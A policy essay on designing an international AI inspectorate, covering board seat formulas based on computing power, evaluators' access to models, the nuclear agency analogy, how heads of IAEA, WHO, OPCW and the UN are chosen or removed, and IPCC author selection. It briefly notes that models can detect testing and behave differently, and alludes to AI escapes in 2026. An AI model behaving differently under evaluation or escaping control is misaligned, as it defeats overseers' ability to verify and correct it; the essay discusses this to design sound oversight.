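Suppose governments created an AI body with 35 seats and divided them according to computing power. Companies train and run their models on clusters, which are groups of linked chips. According to the UN AI Panel's report, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters in 2025, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%.

Multiplying 35 by these shares gives the United States 26.25 seats, China 5.25 and the other countries 3.5. Rounding down fills 34 seats, and the last one goes to the other countries because they have the largest leftover fraction. The United States would therefore have 26 seats, China five and the other countries four between them. A two-thirds majority of 35 is 24 votes, so the United States could pass a budget, amend the rules or suspend a member by itself. The other nine votes could never change a result,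 so governments would seem to have little reason to want one.

These figures count clusters by location rather than by who controls them, so a data centre that an American company runs in the Gulf counts towards the other countries. They leave out smaller clusters and any secret ones. The Indian Express described the 75% as a share of global computing capacity, which is a broader claim than the panel made.

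Other measures would produce very different boards, so negotiators would have to agree on a measure before dividing the seats. American institutions released 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the UN AI Panel. Dividing the seats in proportion would give them 19, 12 and four. The United States would keep its simple majority but lose its two-thirds majority, and China would have exactly enough votes to block a budget. High-income countries had 97% of the capacity of the top 500 high-performance computing systems as of June 2025, according to the World Bank. By that measure, China would share one seat with all the other low- and middle-income countries.

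Dividing seats by population gives almost the opposite result. India and China each have a little over a sixth of the world's people, so each would get about six seats, while the United States would get one or two. Such a board could claim to represent humanity, although governments would still cast the votes, including unelected ones. It would also give very little say to the country with most of the equipment.

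Treating states equally would mean electing all 35 board members, with no reserved seats. With 193 UN members, the average state would serve less than one year in five. The United States and China would have at most one vote each, and in some years neither might have a seat. The board could then pass demanding rules for frontier laboratories even if none of its members had such a laboratory.

The nuclear agency's rule would keep the United States and China on the board permanently, with one vote each. Its weakness for AI is that it designates too many seats. The other eight of the ten most advanced states would come from a group that shares only 10% of the computing power, so they would have little more than 1% each on average, and probably less. The difference between the tenth state and the eleventh would be tiny, yet the tenth would get a near-permanent seat while the eleventh waited its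 turn.

| Rule for 35 seats | United States | China | All others | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 26 | 5 | 4 | Any influence for other states |
| Notable models | 19 | 12 | 4 | Nearly all influence for states other than the two leaders |
| Population | 1 or 2 | About 6 | 27 or 28 | Equality of states, and the leading state's influence |
| Equal votes, all seats elected | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 33 to 35 | The guaranteed presence of the leaders |
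| Nuclear agency's rule | 1 | 1 | 33 | Equal access to seats, and extra votes for the leaders |

A working group at the nuclear agency reached a similar impasse in 1988. It compared six ways of dividing seats: by population, nuclear power, research capability, raw material production, financial contributions, and the number of states in each region. It concluded that no single factor was sufficient. Another group in the 1990s found fair support for a list of criteria but couldn't agree on how much weight to give each.

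For AI, the mixed rule seems the best of those in the table, but with fewer designated seats. The United States and China could have one each, as could the most advanced state in each of the six regions that include neither. That would leave 27 seats for election. The eight designated states would need four more votes to block a two-thirds decision.

The United States may find this unacceptable. It accepted having one vote at the nuclear agency partly because its allies held so many of the others. In 1961 the Soviet Union complained of an "automatic voting majority" for the Western powers and their allies. The United States can't count on such a majority on AI, since it voted against the membership of the UN AI Panel and the General Assembly appointed the members anyway. It might ask for a veto. A veto over the budget would be tolerable, but one over findings about American laboratories would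 defeat the purpose of inspecting them.

### Inspectors and AI evaluators

The nuclear agency's inspectors are its own employees. The Director General appoints the staff. Under the Statute, competence and integrity come first in hiring, but the agency should also try to recruit from as many countries as possible. Inspectors may not take instructions from any government or reveal industrial secrets.

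The agency must consult a state before sending inspectors there. The inspectors may see all relevant places and data and question anyone who works with the material, at any time. The state may send officials to accompany them, provided this does not delay the inspection. Inspectors report any violation to the Director General, who must pass the report to the board. The board then tells the state to correct the violation and informs all members and the UN Security Council. If the state does not comply, the board can cut off the agency's help and ask for the agency's materials back.

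A state's right to refuse an inspector comes from the safeguards agreement it signs with the agency, since the Statute has no rule on this. Under the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, the agency proposes an inspector by name, and the state can object then or later. The agency must then suggest someone else. If a state's repeated refusals hamper inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the board. The right lets a state keep out a person it distrusts without openly rejecting inspection, but the state can also use it to get rid of the inspectors who know its facilities best.

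An AI body would need a similar rule for evaluators, the specialists who test what a model can do. The company, which owns the model, and its home state, which controls access to the premises, would both want the right to object. Some objections would be reasonable, since a laboratory should not have to show its methods to someone who is about to join a competitor. But few people can do this work, and a company that could reject candidates without limit might soon leave no one eligible. One solution would be to allow each side a fixed number of objections and a short deadline for making them, and to report any further refusal to the governing board.

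Access to AI models would be harder to secure than names. According to the UN AI Panel, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and the developers largely design the safety tests. Some methods for checking a model's honesty require access to its internal workings, which outsiders can get only with the company's permission. To match nuclear inspectors' right to see everything, AI inspectors would need access to the model itself, versions from before the company added safeguards, training records and the staff who built it.

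The right to accompany inspectors would be harder to carry over to AI. An official can watch an inspector weigh uranium without affecting the result, but a company employee who watches an AI test learns the questions, and the company could train its next model on them. Evaluators increasingly keep their questions private for this reason. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Evaluators would therefore have to run some tests alone, on equipment the company can't monitor, and the company would have to trust them not to steal a copy of the model, which could be worth billions of dollars.

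### Objections to the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has many civilian uses, is hard to detect and is developing quickly and unpredictably. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Hatz says it supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows which nuclear policies would fail if governments copied them for AI. These are good reasons to study the nuclear agency, but they don't justify copying Article VI, which would work for AI only if the two cases were alike in the relevant ways.

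Software is harder for inspectors to track than fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, but anyone who copies a model leaves the original in place. The usual reply is that inspectors could track chips instead, and both Belfield's scheme and Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal rely on this. The UN AI Panel reports that at several steps in the chip supply chain, a single company has 80% or more of the world market. Tracking chips works for the training of new models, which takes huge numbers of chips, but it fails once a company has published a model for anyone to download. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, whereas the nuclear agency's board can at least ask for its material back.

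Critics also say that an agreement between states can't govern a technology that companies hold. Companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, and they decide for themselves which safeguards to use and when to release a model. But private companies run nuclear plants too, and a state that signs a safeguards agreement takes responsibility for everything on its territory and has to let inspectors into those plants. An AI treaty could work the same way if the companies' home state were willing. In 1957, though, the leading governments had built the technology themselves and knew more about it than any company did. A government that depends on an AI company for information would find it hard to guarantee the company's conduct to other states.

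Disagreement about the danger is a more serious problem. Some governments fear losing control of AI, while others worry more about falling behind. Defenders of the analogy can reply that nuclear diplomacy also began badly. The UN set up an atomic energy commission in 1946, and its members argued for six years, largely about what inspectors could see, before the UN dissolved it. In the same period the United States offered, in the Baruch Plan, to hand the technology to an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to research by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz summarises. The researchers argue that the later non-proliferation treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb.

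Nuclear history therefore suggests that states can disagree for years and still reach an agreement. But those states disagreed about who would control the bomb. After Hiroshima no government doubted that it was dangerous, whereas governments have yet to agree on how dangerous AI is. The escapes of 2026 may bring their views closer, but nothing that happened that year was comparable to Hiroshima.

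Another objection is that the nuclear agency began with much narrower powers than people who cite it tend to assume. In 1957 its main purpose was to spread nuclear technology. It could inspect projects it had helped, and other activities only if the states concerned asked it to. The broad inspections it is known for came after the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, which required every member without nuclear weapons to accept them. Supporters of an AI agency can take this as a reason to start small and add powers later, as Belfield suggests. But that could be too slow, because AI may change more in one year than reactors did between 1957 and 1968.

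Who gets inspected may matter more than any of these differences. The treaty required inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had designated seats, helped to supervise inspections that they did not have to accept themselves. AI inspectors would spend most of their time in the United States and China, which together have 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters. The leading states accepted a nuclear agency that mainly inspected others, which is little evidence of whether they would accept an AI agency that mainly inspected them.

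The agency's powers have grown slowly, but its board has had the same 35 seats since the 1980s. States widened the inspectors' work through a separate treaty, without having to rewrite Article VI. In 1982 Spain proposed a formula that would have set the number of seats according to the size of the membership and given designated seats to the states with the most nuclear generating capacity, using figures verified by the agency. Developing countries largely ignored the idea, and the Soviet Union opposed a later version. An AI body could adopt a similar formula based on declared computing power at its foundation, before any state had a seat to lose, and recalculate the designated seats every two or three years. It could use the same figures to decide where to send inspectors, so that a state which exaggerated its computing power to win a seat would also face more inspections.

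## How the head of such a body could be chosen

The 35 governments on the nuclear agency's board choose its Director General, who hires the inspectors and passes their findings to the board. The head of an AI inspectorate would do similar work. That person might have to report that an American or Chinese laboratory had broken its promises, so the American and Chinese governments would care a great deal about who held the post.

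In most international organisations, governments nominate candidates, a small group of states picks one or draws up a shortlist, and the full membership then approves the choice or votes on the shortlist. The rules differ mainly in how much the small group decides.

| Post | Who decides | Majority | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | Security Council recommends one person, General Assembly appoints | Nine of 15 in the Council, with no veto | Five years, normally renewed once |
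| Nuclear agency, Director General | Board of 35 appoints, General Conference approves | Two thirds of board members voting | Four years, no limit on terms |
| World Health Organization (WHO), Director-General | Board of 34 proposes up to three people, all members choose | Two thirds at first, then more than half | Five years, renewable once |
| Chemical weapons agency, Director-General | Council of 41 recommends, all members appoint | Consensus if possible, otherwise two thirds | Four years, renewable once |
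| Climate panel, Chair | All member governments | More than half, with a run-off | One term, usually five to seven years |

### Close votes at the nuclear agency

In 2009 the nuclear agency's board had to replace Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer who had served three terms. Industrialised states mostly preferred Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, while many developing states wanted Abdul Samad Minty, a South African diplomat. Neither won two thirds of the vote in March, so the board reopened nominations. On 2 July Amano beat Minty by 23 votes to 11, with one abstention. Abstentions don't count, so he needed two thirds of the 34 votes cast, which meant at least 23. If the abstaining government had voted for Minty, Amano would have fallen one vote short, because he would have needed 24.

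A two-thirds rule is meant to produce a head both camps can accept. Amano barely won, and a few months later he told American diplomats that he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on key decisions, according to a US embassy cable that WikiLeaks published in 2010. The cable gives only the Americans' version, and a new head may well flatter every large member in private. But if the head of an AI inspectorate said this to American officials, China would have good reason to refuse the next inspection.

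Amano died in office in July 2019, and four people ran to succeed him. Rafael Grossi of Argentina and Cornel Feruta of Romania were diplomats, Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso was a geophysicist who ran the nuclear test ban organisation, and Marta Žiaková was Slovakia's chief nuclear regulator. The last round was between the two diplomats, and Grossi won it by 24 votes to 10, with one abstention.

### The WHO's open election

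Until 2017 the WHO's board nominated one candidate, and the World Health Assembly, where every member state has a vote, could only accept or reject that person. That year the board nominated three of the six candidates. The three were Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, a former health and foreign minister of Ethiopia; David Nabarro, a British doctor and UN official; and Sania Nishtar, a Pakistani cardiologist and former minister.

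Tedros led the first ballot with 95 votes, against 52 for Nabarro and 38 for Nishtar, who dropped out. On the second ballot he had 121 votes and Nabarro 62, which left him one vote short of the two thirds he needed to win. The third ballot needed only a simple majority, and he won it by 133 to 50. Because the threshold fell, a minority could delay the result by an hour or two but not prevent it.

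Open elections have drawbacks. Candidates need to court governments all over the world, which is easier when a foreign ministry pays for their travel, and the winner may owe favours to a regional bloc. The African Union endorsed Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus well before he was elected head of the World Health Organization.

In AI the bigger risk is that the members elect someone the United States opposes. The nuclear agency survived a similar dispute in 1961, when its members appointed Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish physicist, over strong Soviet objections. The Soviet Union came to accept him during his 20 years in office. However, Eklund's inspectors had no right to enter Soviet plants, while AI inspectors would most want to enter American laboratories.

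### The climate panel's Chair

The climate panel's Chair leads its scientists, while a separate secretary runs its small staff. The 195 member governments nominate candidates for Chair and have one vote each. Four scientists ran at the meeting in Nairobi in July 2023, and Jim Skea, a British energy researcher, beat Thelma Krug of Brazil by 90 votes to 69 in the run-off. All four had already held senior positions on the panel, so governments could choose by nationality, sex or style of leadership with little risk of electing someone incompetent.

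An AI assessment body could copy this separation fairly easily. The UN AI Panel has gone further in one respect, since its members elected their own co-chairs and governments had no vote. The separation works less well for an inspectorate, where the person who manages the staff also has to defend the staff's technical findings to hostile governments.

### The veto at the United Nations

In 2026 the UN was choosing a successor to António Guterres. According to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*, member states nominate candidates, alone or in groups, and each candidate must submit a vision statement and disclose how they finance their campaign. The candidates answer questions in webcast sessions. The process then becomes secret. Members of the Security Council mark each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion" in straw polls, and the Council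 doesn't disclose who voted which way.

By 4 December the Council had held ten of these polls without agreeing on anyone, as Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reported. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led the tenth with 11 votes in favour and four against. Two of the four came from permanent members, any of which can veto a candidate. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes in favour and five against, one of them from a permanent member. Grossi, who still headed the nuclear agency, had seven in favour and eight against, three of them from permanent members.

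Grynspan's 11 votes out of 15 would have met even a two-thirds requirement, but they were not enough under the UN's rule, and the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, began to talk of a caretaker. In an earlier deadlock, in 1950, the Soviet Union refused to accept a second term for Trygve Lie, and the General Assembly extended his time in office by three years on its own authority. In the next deadlock, in 1961, the Soviet Union wanted three people to share the job, but U Thant became acting secretary-general.

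The argument for giving the United States and China a veto over the head of an AI body is that both would have to admit its inspectors. The UN's experience suggests that with a veto they might leave the post empty, which would suit a government that didn't want inspections. A limited right of objection would be safer. Each of the two could strike one or two names from the first list of candidates, without giving reasons, and would then have one vote like everyone else.

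Grossi's candidacy raises a separate problem, because he was campaigning for the votes of governments whose disputes his inspectors had to handle. *End the UNSC control on picking the next UN chief*, in the Hindustan Times, says the UN asked candidates to resign from any UN jobs they held, but the nuclear agency is a separate organisation with its own board. His campaign need not have influenced any report to create suspicion, which an AI body could avoid by requiring its head to resign before running for another office.

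### Removing a head

The UN Charter, the nuclear agency's Statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention contain no procedure for dismissing the head of the organisation. The Convention set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (the chemical weapons agency), and the United States had its first Director-General, José Bustani, dismissed despite the lack of a procedure.

Bustani was a Brazilian diplomat. In 2000 the members had unanimously reappointed him for a second term, due to end in 2005. In early 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and of acting without consulting members. Bustani believed it really objected to his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent the agency's inspectors there a year before the American invasion. The United States paid more than a fifth of the agency's budget, so other members had to consider what would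 happen to the agency if those payments stopped.

The Americans first tried to remove the agency's head through its Executive Council in March. The motion got 17 votes in favour and five against, with 18 abstentions. It failed because the Council needs two thirds of all its 41 members, or at least 28 votes. In April the Americans called a special session of the full membership, which voted 48 to seven for removal, with 43 abstentions. That motion passed because the full conference needs only two thirds of the members that vote for or against. The 48 states in favour were about a third of the agency's roughly 145 members.

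The difference lay in how the two bodies treated abstentions. In both votes, many governments apparently didn't want to dismiss Bustani but didn't want to oppose the United States either. Their abstentions protected him in the Council but made no difference in the conference. An AI body that wants its head to be able to stay in office after a dispute with a powerful member should therefore calculate the majority needed for dismissal as a share of all its members.

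Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In Judgment 2232, of July 2003, the tribunal ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. The judges reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that it could not do so if governments were free to end the term whenever they liked. They accepted that an organisation could dismiss its head for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body. They awarded Bustani his lost salary and 50,000 euros in moral damages. The agency already had a new Director-General by then, and the ruling did not reinstate Bustani. The prospect of such damages may not deter a government that wants to remove an inspector before a particular inspection.

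Governments that want to replace a head more often wait for the term to end. In 1996, 14 of the 15 Security Council members voted to give Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term as Secretary-General, but the United States vetoed him. In 2001 the oil company ExxonMobil sent a memo asking the White House whether it could replace the climate panel's Chair, the atmospheric scientist Robert Watson. The American government declined to renominate him the next year. He ran without its support and lost to Rajendra Pachauri of India by 76 votes to 49.

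A single term would make this kind of pressure useless. Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres, offered to serve only five years because, as Khaleej Times' *UN chief race* (2026) quotes her, "a single term frees the next secretary-general to make hard choices". The offer evidently didn't help her, since she came last in the tenth poll, but a single term is a sound idea for an inspectorate. It has two drawbacks. Members lose an experienced head just as he or she has learned the job, and a head thinking about the next employer can be as compliant as one who wants a second term. Six or seven years without renewal would reduce the first problem, while the second needs a rule on later employment.

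### Nationality, independence and performance

*Who runs the international system?* (2019), by Paul Novosad and Eric Werker, compares the nationalities of the most senior officials in the UN Secretariat over 60 years with the characteristics of their countries. Small, rich democracies, especially the Nordic countries, held far more posts than their size would suggest. Democracy, spending on diplomacy, and economic and military power all predicted a country's share, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the supply of qualified people. The shares also changed slowly. At the nuclear agency, two Swedes, Eklund and Hans Blix, held the top post from 1961 to 1997.

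Their data show which countries win posts but don't measure how well the appointees do the job. They do give some support to poorer countries' suspicion that a state's wealth and diplomatic effort still count in UN hiring, which in principle is based on competence and fair geographical spread. Unless an AI body rotates its top post among regions, its first heads will probably come from a few rich countries. But strict rotation would reduce the number of candidates, and few regions have many people who know both AI and international organisations.

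Ranjit Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) comes closer to measuring performance. Lall used the scores that donor governments had given 53 international organisations to study why some did better. Organisations tended to score higher if their staff could, in practice, set the agenda and make policy without interference from member states. Formal independence explained little. Staff had more independence in practice where they had allies outside government, such as charities, companies and other organisations, and where the work was too technical for states to supervise closely.

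There are reasons for caution. The scores are donors' opinions, mostly of bodies that deliver aid, and an inspectorate might behave differently. States may also leave an organisation alone because it already works well, although Lall tries to rule this out statistically. He also measured the autonomy of the whole staff, not just the head.

If Lall is right, a clause forbidding the head to take instructions from governments would not achieve much by itself. The technical difficulty of AI would help the body stay independent, since few foreign ministries could second-guess an evaluator. Finding suitable allies would be harder, because the obvious ones are the frontier laboratories, which have the expertise and the computing power. An inspectorate would be worse off if it gained independence from governments by depending on the companies it inspects. Universities and national safety institutes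 would make better allies, though the institutes belong to governments.

### Scientist, diplomat, regulator or former executive

No study compares how well scientists, diplomats, regulators and executives run international organisations, and a good one would be hard to do because there are so few heads to compare. Arguments for one background over another rest on individual cases and on what the work requires.

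A scientist could tell when a laboratory's explanation made no sense, and other researchers would be more willing to work for a body led by one. Eklund's tenure shows that a scientist can run an inspectorate for a long time. But a prominent AI researcher will have taken public positions on how dangerous the technology is, and a government that disagreed could dismiss every finding as the head's old opinion. Technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly, so after five years of budgets and board meetings, a head who had left research to take the post would rely on the staff's judgement much as a diplomat would.

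Diplomats know how to get reluctant governments to agree, which is a large part of the job and probably explains why the nuclear agency's board has preferred them. But they have spent their careers defending one state. Human Rights Watch's *UAE Secretary-General Candidate Whitewashes Abuses* objects to Nusseibeh on these grounds. As ambassador, she rejected as "categorically untrue" allegations that the UAE supported a Sudanese militia, though a UN panel of experts had found them credible. An ambassador has to present the government's position, so perhaps any diplomat from a country under investigation would have done something similar. But the head of an inspectorate must defend experts against governments that deny their findings, and a candidate who has spoken for such a government should expect hard questions about it.

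A regulator has experience of the work, which includes demanding documents from companies, protecting trade secrets and writing decisions that survive an appeal. But regulators are used to having legal powers, and the head of an international body often can only persuade. There are also few experienced AI regulators, and an American administration that rejects central control of AI might see a European one as representing what it opposes. Someone who had regulated aviation, medicines or nuclear power would be easier to accept and could learn the technology.

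A former laboratory executive would know how companies test their models, where the unfavourable results are likely to be, and which requests would be impossible to meet. The nuclear agency is a partial precedent, since Eklund had directed reactor development at AB Atomenergi, a company partly owned by the Swedish state. But AB Atomenergi was not one of a handful of companies the agency existed to monitor. A former OpenAI executive would be judging OpenAI's competitors, perhaps while still holding OpenAI shares. Selling the shares and waiting out a cooling-off period would remove the financial conflict, but not old friendships and enmities. Most candidates would also be American or Chinese, and the United States and China, the two most important members, would each find the other's candidates unacceptable.

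The best head for an inspectorate seems to be a regulator from another high-risk industry who has also negotiated between governments, with a strong chief scientist as deputy. Former laboratory staff would be more useful in less senior posts, where they could design tests without deciding whether a company had failed them. A scientist should chair an assessment body. A diplomat can lead a forum or development agency well, because most of the work is persuading governments to take part.

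### What AI bodies specify, and what the next Secretary-General will decide

None of the proposals from governments and companies described earlier includes a method for choosing a head. The World AI Cooperation Organization, China's project, may be the first to set one. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026) reports that its founding agreement covers the organisation's structure and decision-making procedure, but doesn't describe either. The number of signatories has since risen from 29 to 38, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

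At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, members held four sessions on its main documents, which cover the council, secretariat and financial rules. According to IRIB News' *پیشنهاد ایران برای ایجاد دپارتمان اخلاق هوش مصنوعی*, Emadoddin Fatemizadeh, an Iranian official, said the texts were not yet final and hoped the council would meet formally the following month. None of these accounts names a head. If China provides the first head as well as the headquarters, other members will find it harder to believe that the organisation belongs to them equally.

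The next UN Secretary-General is due to take office on 1 January 2027, and in early December nobody knew who it would be. The new Secretary-General will have several decisions to make about AI, the most important being whom to recommend for the UN AI Panel. Under the terms of reference in the UN General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends the panel's forty members and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. The current members took their seats in February 2026, so the new Secretary-General should be choosing their successors by early 2029. He or she will also decide whether to keep Amandeep Singh Gill as envoy for digital technologies.

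If governments create an AI agency inside the UN, the Secretary-General could also help choose its head. For example, the Secretary-General nominates the head of the UN Environment Programme, and the General Assembly elects them. Using the same method for AI would avoid a separate contest among governments. But the Secretary-General owes the job to the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States and China. A caretaker Secretary-General could make the same nomination, but would have even less authority to resist those members.

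## How the climate panel chooses its scientists, and what carries over to AI

The UN Secretary-General recommends all forty members of the UN AI Panel. Nobody has that much influence over who writes for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and other organisations nominate its authors, an elected committee chooses among the nominees, and governments later review the summary of each report line by line. Designers of new scientific panels often start from this model. For example, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell studied it in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* for lessons on setting up a panel on antimicrobial resistance.

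### From nomination to selection

The climate panel's authors are volunteers who review published studies in three working groups, on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. Governments elect the Chair, the vice-chairs and the working groups' co-chairs, who make up the Bureau that oversees the authors. Governments agreed on the outlines for the current, seventh round of reports in February 2025, and on 7 March the panel invited member countries, observer organisations and Bureau members to nominate authors, according to a letter from the IPCC (2025).

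A scientist normally applies through a national focal point, often the environment ministry or the weather service, which decides whose names to send on. Tandon (2023) reports in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* that some governments forward the CVs they receive, while others screen candidates first. Adam Standring, a sociologist who has interviewed dozens of the panel's authors, told Tandon that in some countries "you have to be 'friendly' to the government".

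A scientist whose ministry won't nominate them can be nominated by an observer organisation instead. Any non-profit body with relevant expertise can seek observer status, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). An oil company therefore can't become an observer and nominate its own staff, though a non-profit trade association could.

This second route probably mattered a great deal in 2025. The Trump administration stayed away from the meeting that agreed the outlines and ordered some federal scientists to stop working on the assessment, according to *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025). The US government's ocean and atmosphere agency has one author in this round, down from eight in the previous one. Yet 55 of the new authors work in the United States, more than in any other country except Britain. An AI body would need a similar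 route, since the American government opposes such bodies and many of the relevant experts work in the United States.

Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), the Bureau members responsible for each working group then choose the authors. They may also pick people whom nobody nominated but whose publications they know. They must aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and experienced authors, and a balance of women and men. They should include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. Afterwards they report to governments on how far they met these aims. Governments give general guidance but have no vote on individual names.

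Some governments want more control. In submissions collected at the IPCC's March session (IPCC, 2026), Russia called the latest selection unbalanced and asked for "unconditional priority" for experts nominated by governments, which would largely close the second route. Kenya wanted clearer criteria and better representation of Africa, while Saudi Arabia and Norway saw no need to amend the rules. According to a paper for the same session (IPCC, 2026), it was unclear whether each working group's Bureau members or the whole Bureau made the final choice of authors. The panel had appointed hundreds of people the year before without settling this, so the ambiguity evidently does little harm as long as the Bureau members agree.

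### Who the authors are

For the seventh assessment, the Bureau chose 664 of 3,771 nominees, or about 18%, according to the IPCC (2025). Women make up 46% of those chosen, compared with 33% in the sixth assessment. For a special report on cities in the same round, the IPCC selected 97 authors from 1,201 nominations, or about 8%.

By Tandon's count, Europe has more than 200 of the 664 authors, South America about 80 and Africa about 70. Among countries, Britain has the most with 59, followed by the United States with 55, Australia with 34, Germany with 32 and China with 29.

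The share of authors from poorer countries depends on how one counts. The panel's own figure is 51%, which includes countries "with economies in transition", mostly formerly communist states. Tandon found that half the authors are citizens of countries in the global south, but only 42% work there. She defines the global south as Africa, Latin America, Asia without Japan, and the Pacific without Australia and New Zealand. Of the 59 authors in Britain, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. A Kenyan at a London university counts towards the global south by citizenship, but may have less contact with Kenyan officials and less access to unpublished local data than a colleague in Nairobi.

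| Assessment | Authors | Working in the global south | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | About 100 | 10% | 8% |
| Sixth, 2021 to 2023 | 721 | 38% | About a third |
| Seventh, due from 2028 | 664 | 42% | 46% |

The older figures come from *IPCC's special report on cities is its first with majority-women authorship team* (Tandon, 2025). Tandon and her colleagues at the news site Carbon Brief listed the authors and review editors of every report since 1990, more than 5,600 in all, and the country of each person's institution. They left out contributing authors, who supply shorter passages. Some early reports gave only initials, so they used web searches and a ChatGPT-based tool to find first names and guess gender. The oldest figures for women may therefore be slightly wrong, but such errors could hardly explain the rise in women's share from 8% to 46%.

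The summaries, which far more people read, draw their authors from a narrower group of countries. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, found that 60% of the people who drafted them in the fifth and sixth assessments came from 14 countries, and 34% came from the United States, Germany and Britain alone.

Tandon's data don't cover the authors' disciplines or the research they cite. Andreas Bjurström and Merritt Polk examined the roughly 14,000 references in the third assessment, published in 2001, and found that the physical sciences dominated, with economics well ahead of the other social sciences. Esteve Corbera and colleagues (2016) traced the education, careers and joint publications of the authors who wrote about limiting climate change in the fifth assessment. They found that economists, engineers and natural scientists were central, and that scholars from the humanities barely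 took part. Each of these two studies covers a single assessment, so neither shows whether the share of social scientists has grown.

Corbera and colleagues also found that many authors, including some from other countries, had trained at American and British institutions, which complicates the case for geographical balance. *Participant Diversity*, a book chapter on how the panel selects authors, distinguishes substantive reasons for diversity (roughly, that a mixed team may know more) from instrumental ones (that readers may trust it more). If authors from thirty countries studied at the same few universities, the team may gain trust without gaining much range of thought. The same could easily happen in AI, where a few American and British universities train many researchers.

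### Drafting and review

Once the Bureau has chosen the authors, they go through the following steps.

1. They write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed research, and have to identify competing views that have significant scientific support.
2. Outside experts comment on the draft, normally for eight weeks.
3. Governments and experts comment on a second draft for at least another eight weeks. Each government sends a single set of comments.
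4. The authors write the final draft. Two to four review editors for each chapter, who did not write it, check that the authors have considered every substantive comment.
5. Governments send written comments on the summary and then meet to approve it.

The panel later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can check whether a government asked for a change and why the authors accepted or refused it. But they can't always tell which government asked. Most of the countries' names had been removed from the published comments on a 2014 summary that Hughes studied.

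Governments also differ widely in their ability to use the review. In a survey that Hughes cites, about 32% of the developing and transition countries that answered had not reviewed any reports from the third or fourth assessment, compared with 12.5% of developed countries. Few governments replied, and she suspects the real gap was wider.

### How governments approve a summary

A working group's report runs to more than 1,000 pages, and its Summary for Policymakers to about 30. Governments "approve" the summary, which means they discuss and agree on every line. They only "accept" the full report's chapters, which means they regard them as comprehensive, objective and balanced. After that, authors may change a chapter only to make minor corrections or to keep it consistent with the summary (IPCC, 2024).

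An approval session lasts about five days and often runs through the last night. The staff project the text on a screen, and the scientists who wrote each passage sit beside the chair. Delegates propose new wording, and the scientists say whether it agrees with the chapter and the research behind it. If the delegates can't agree, the chair sends those most concerned to a smaller meeting with the scientists to look for wording that everyone can accept.

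The panel works by consensus, but a government that still disagrees can have its view recorded. Being on record can discourage a lone objector. At a session in 1995, Saudi Arabia repeatedly opposed a sentence, then gave way when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

Around 100 governments attend the panel's sessions, but Hughes estimates that only about 30 take an active part. She counted how often reports of the sixth assessment's sessions mentioned each country. Of the interventions by the 30 most active participants, the European Union and its members made 24%, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. Her count doesn't measure influence, since a delegate who speaks twice can change more than another who speaks fifty times. But it suggests that approval by all governments usually means that a few dozen take an active part and the rest don't object.

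### Does approval strengthen the findings?

Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that it gives the findings political weight, because a government that has agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss it as the opinion of foreign scientists. Climate negotiators use the summaries as a common set of facts. The panel's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming helped turn that limit from a political demand into a target that scientists studied in detail. Approval also gives a say to countries that supply few authors. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made about 6% of the interventions in the sixth assessment's sessions, often in support of the scientists.

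But the weight that government approval gives a report has limits. In December 2018, two months after governments approved the 1.5°C report, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" it.

Critics think government approval weakens the findings, and an approval session in April 2014 gave them good evidence. The draft summary on limiting climate change showed how emissions had changed in groups of countries sorted by income. Several rich countries wanted such categories because the existing treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, set emission limits only for developed countries. Some developing countries with fast-growing emissions objected that negotiators would use the figures in talks on a new agreement. A smaller group met over three days but found no compromise, and the governments deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs.

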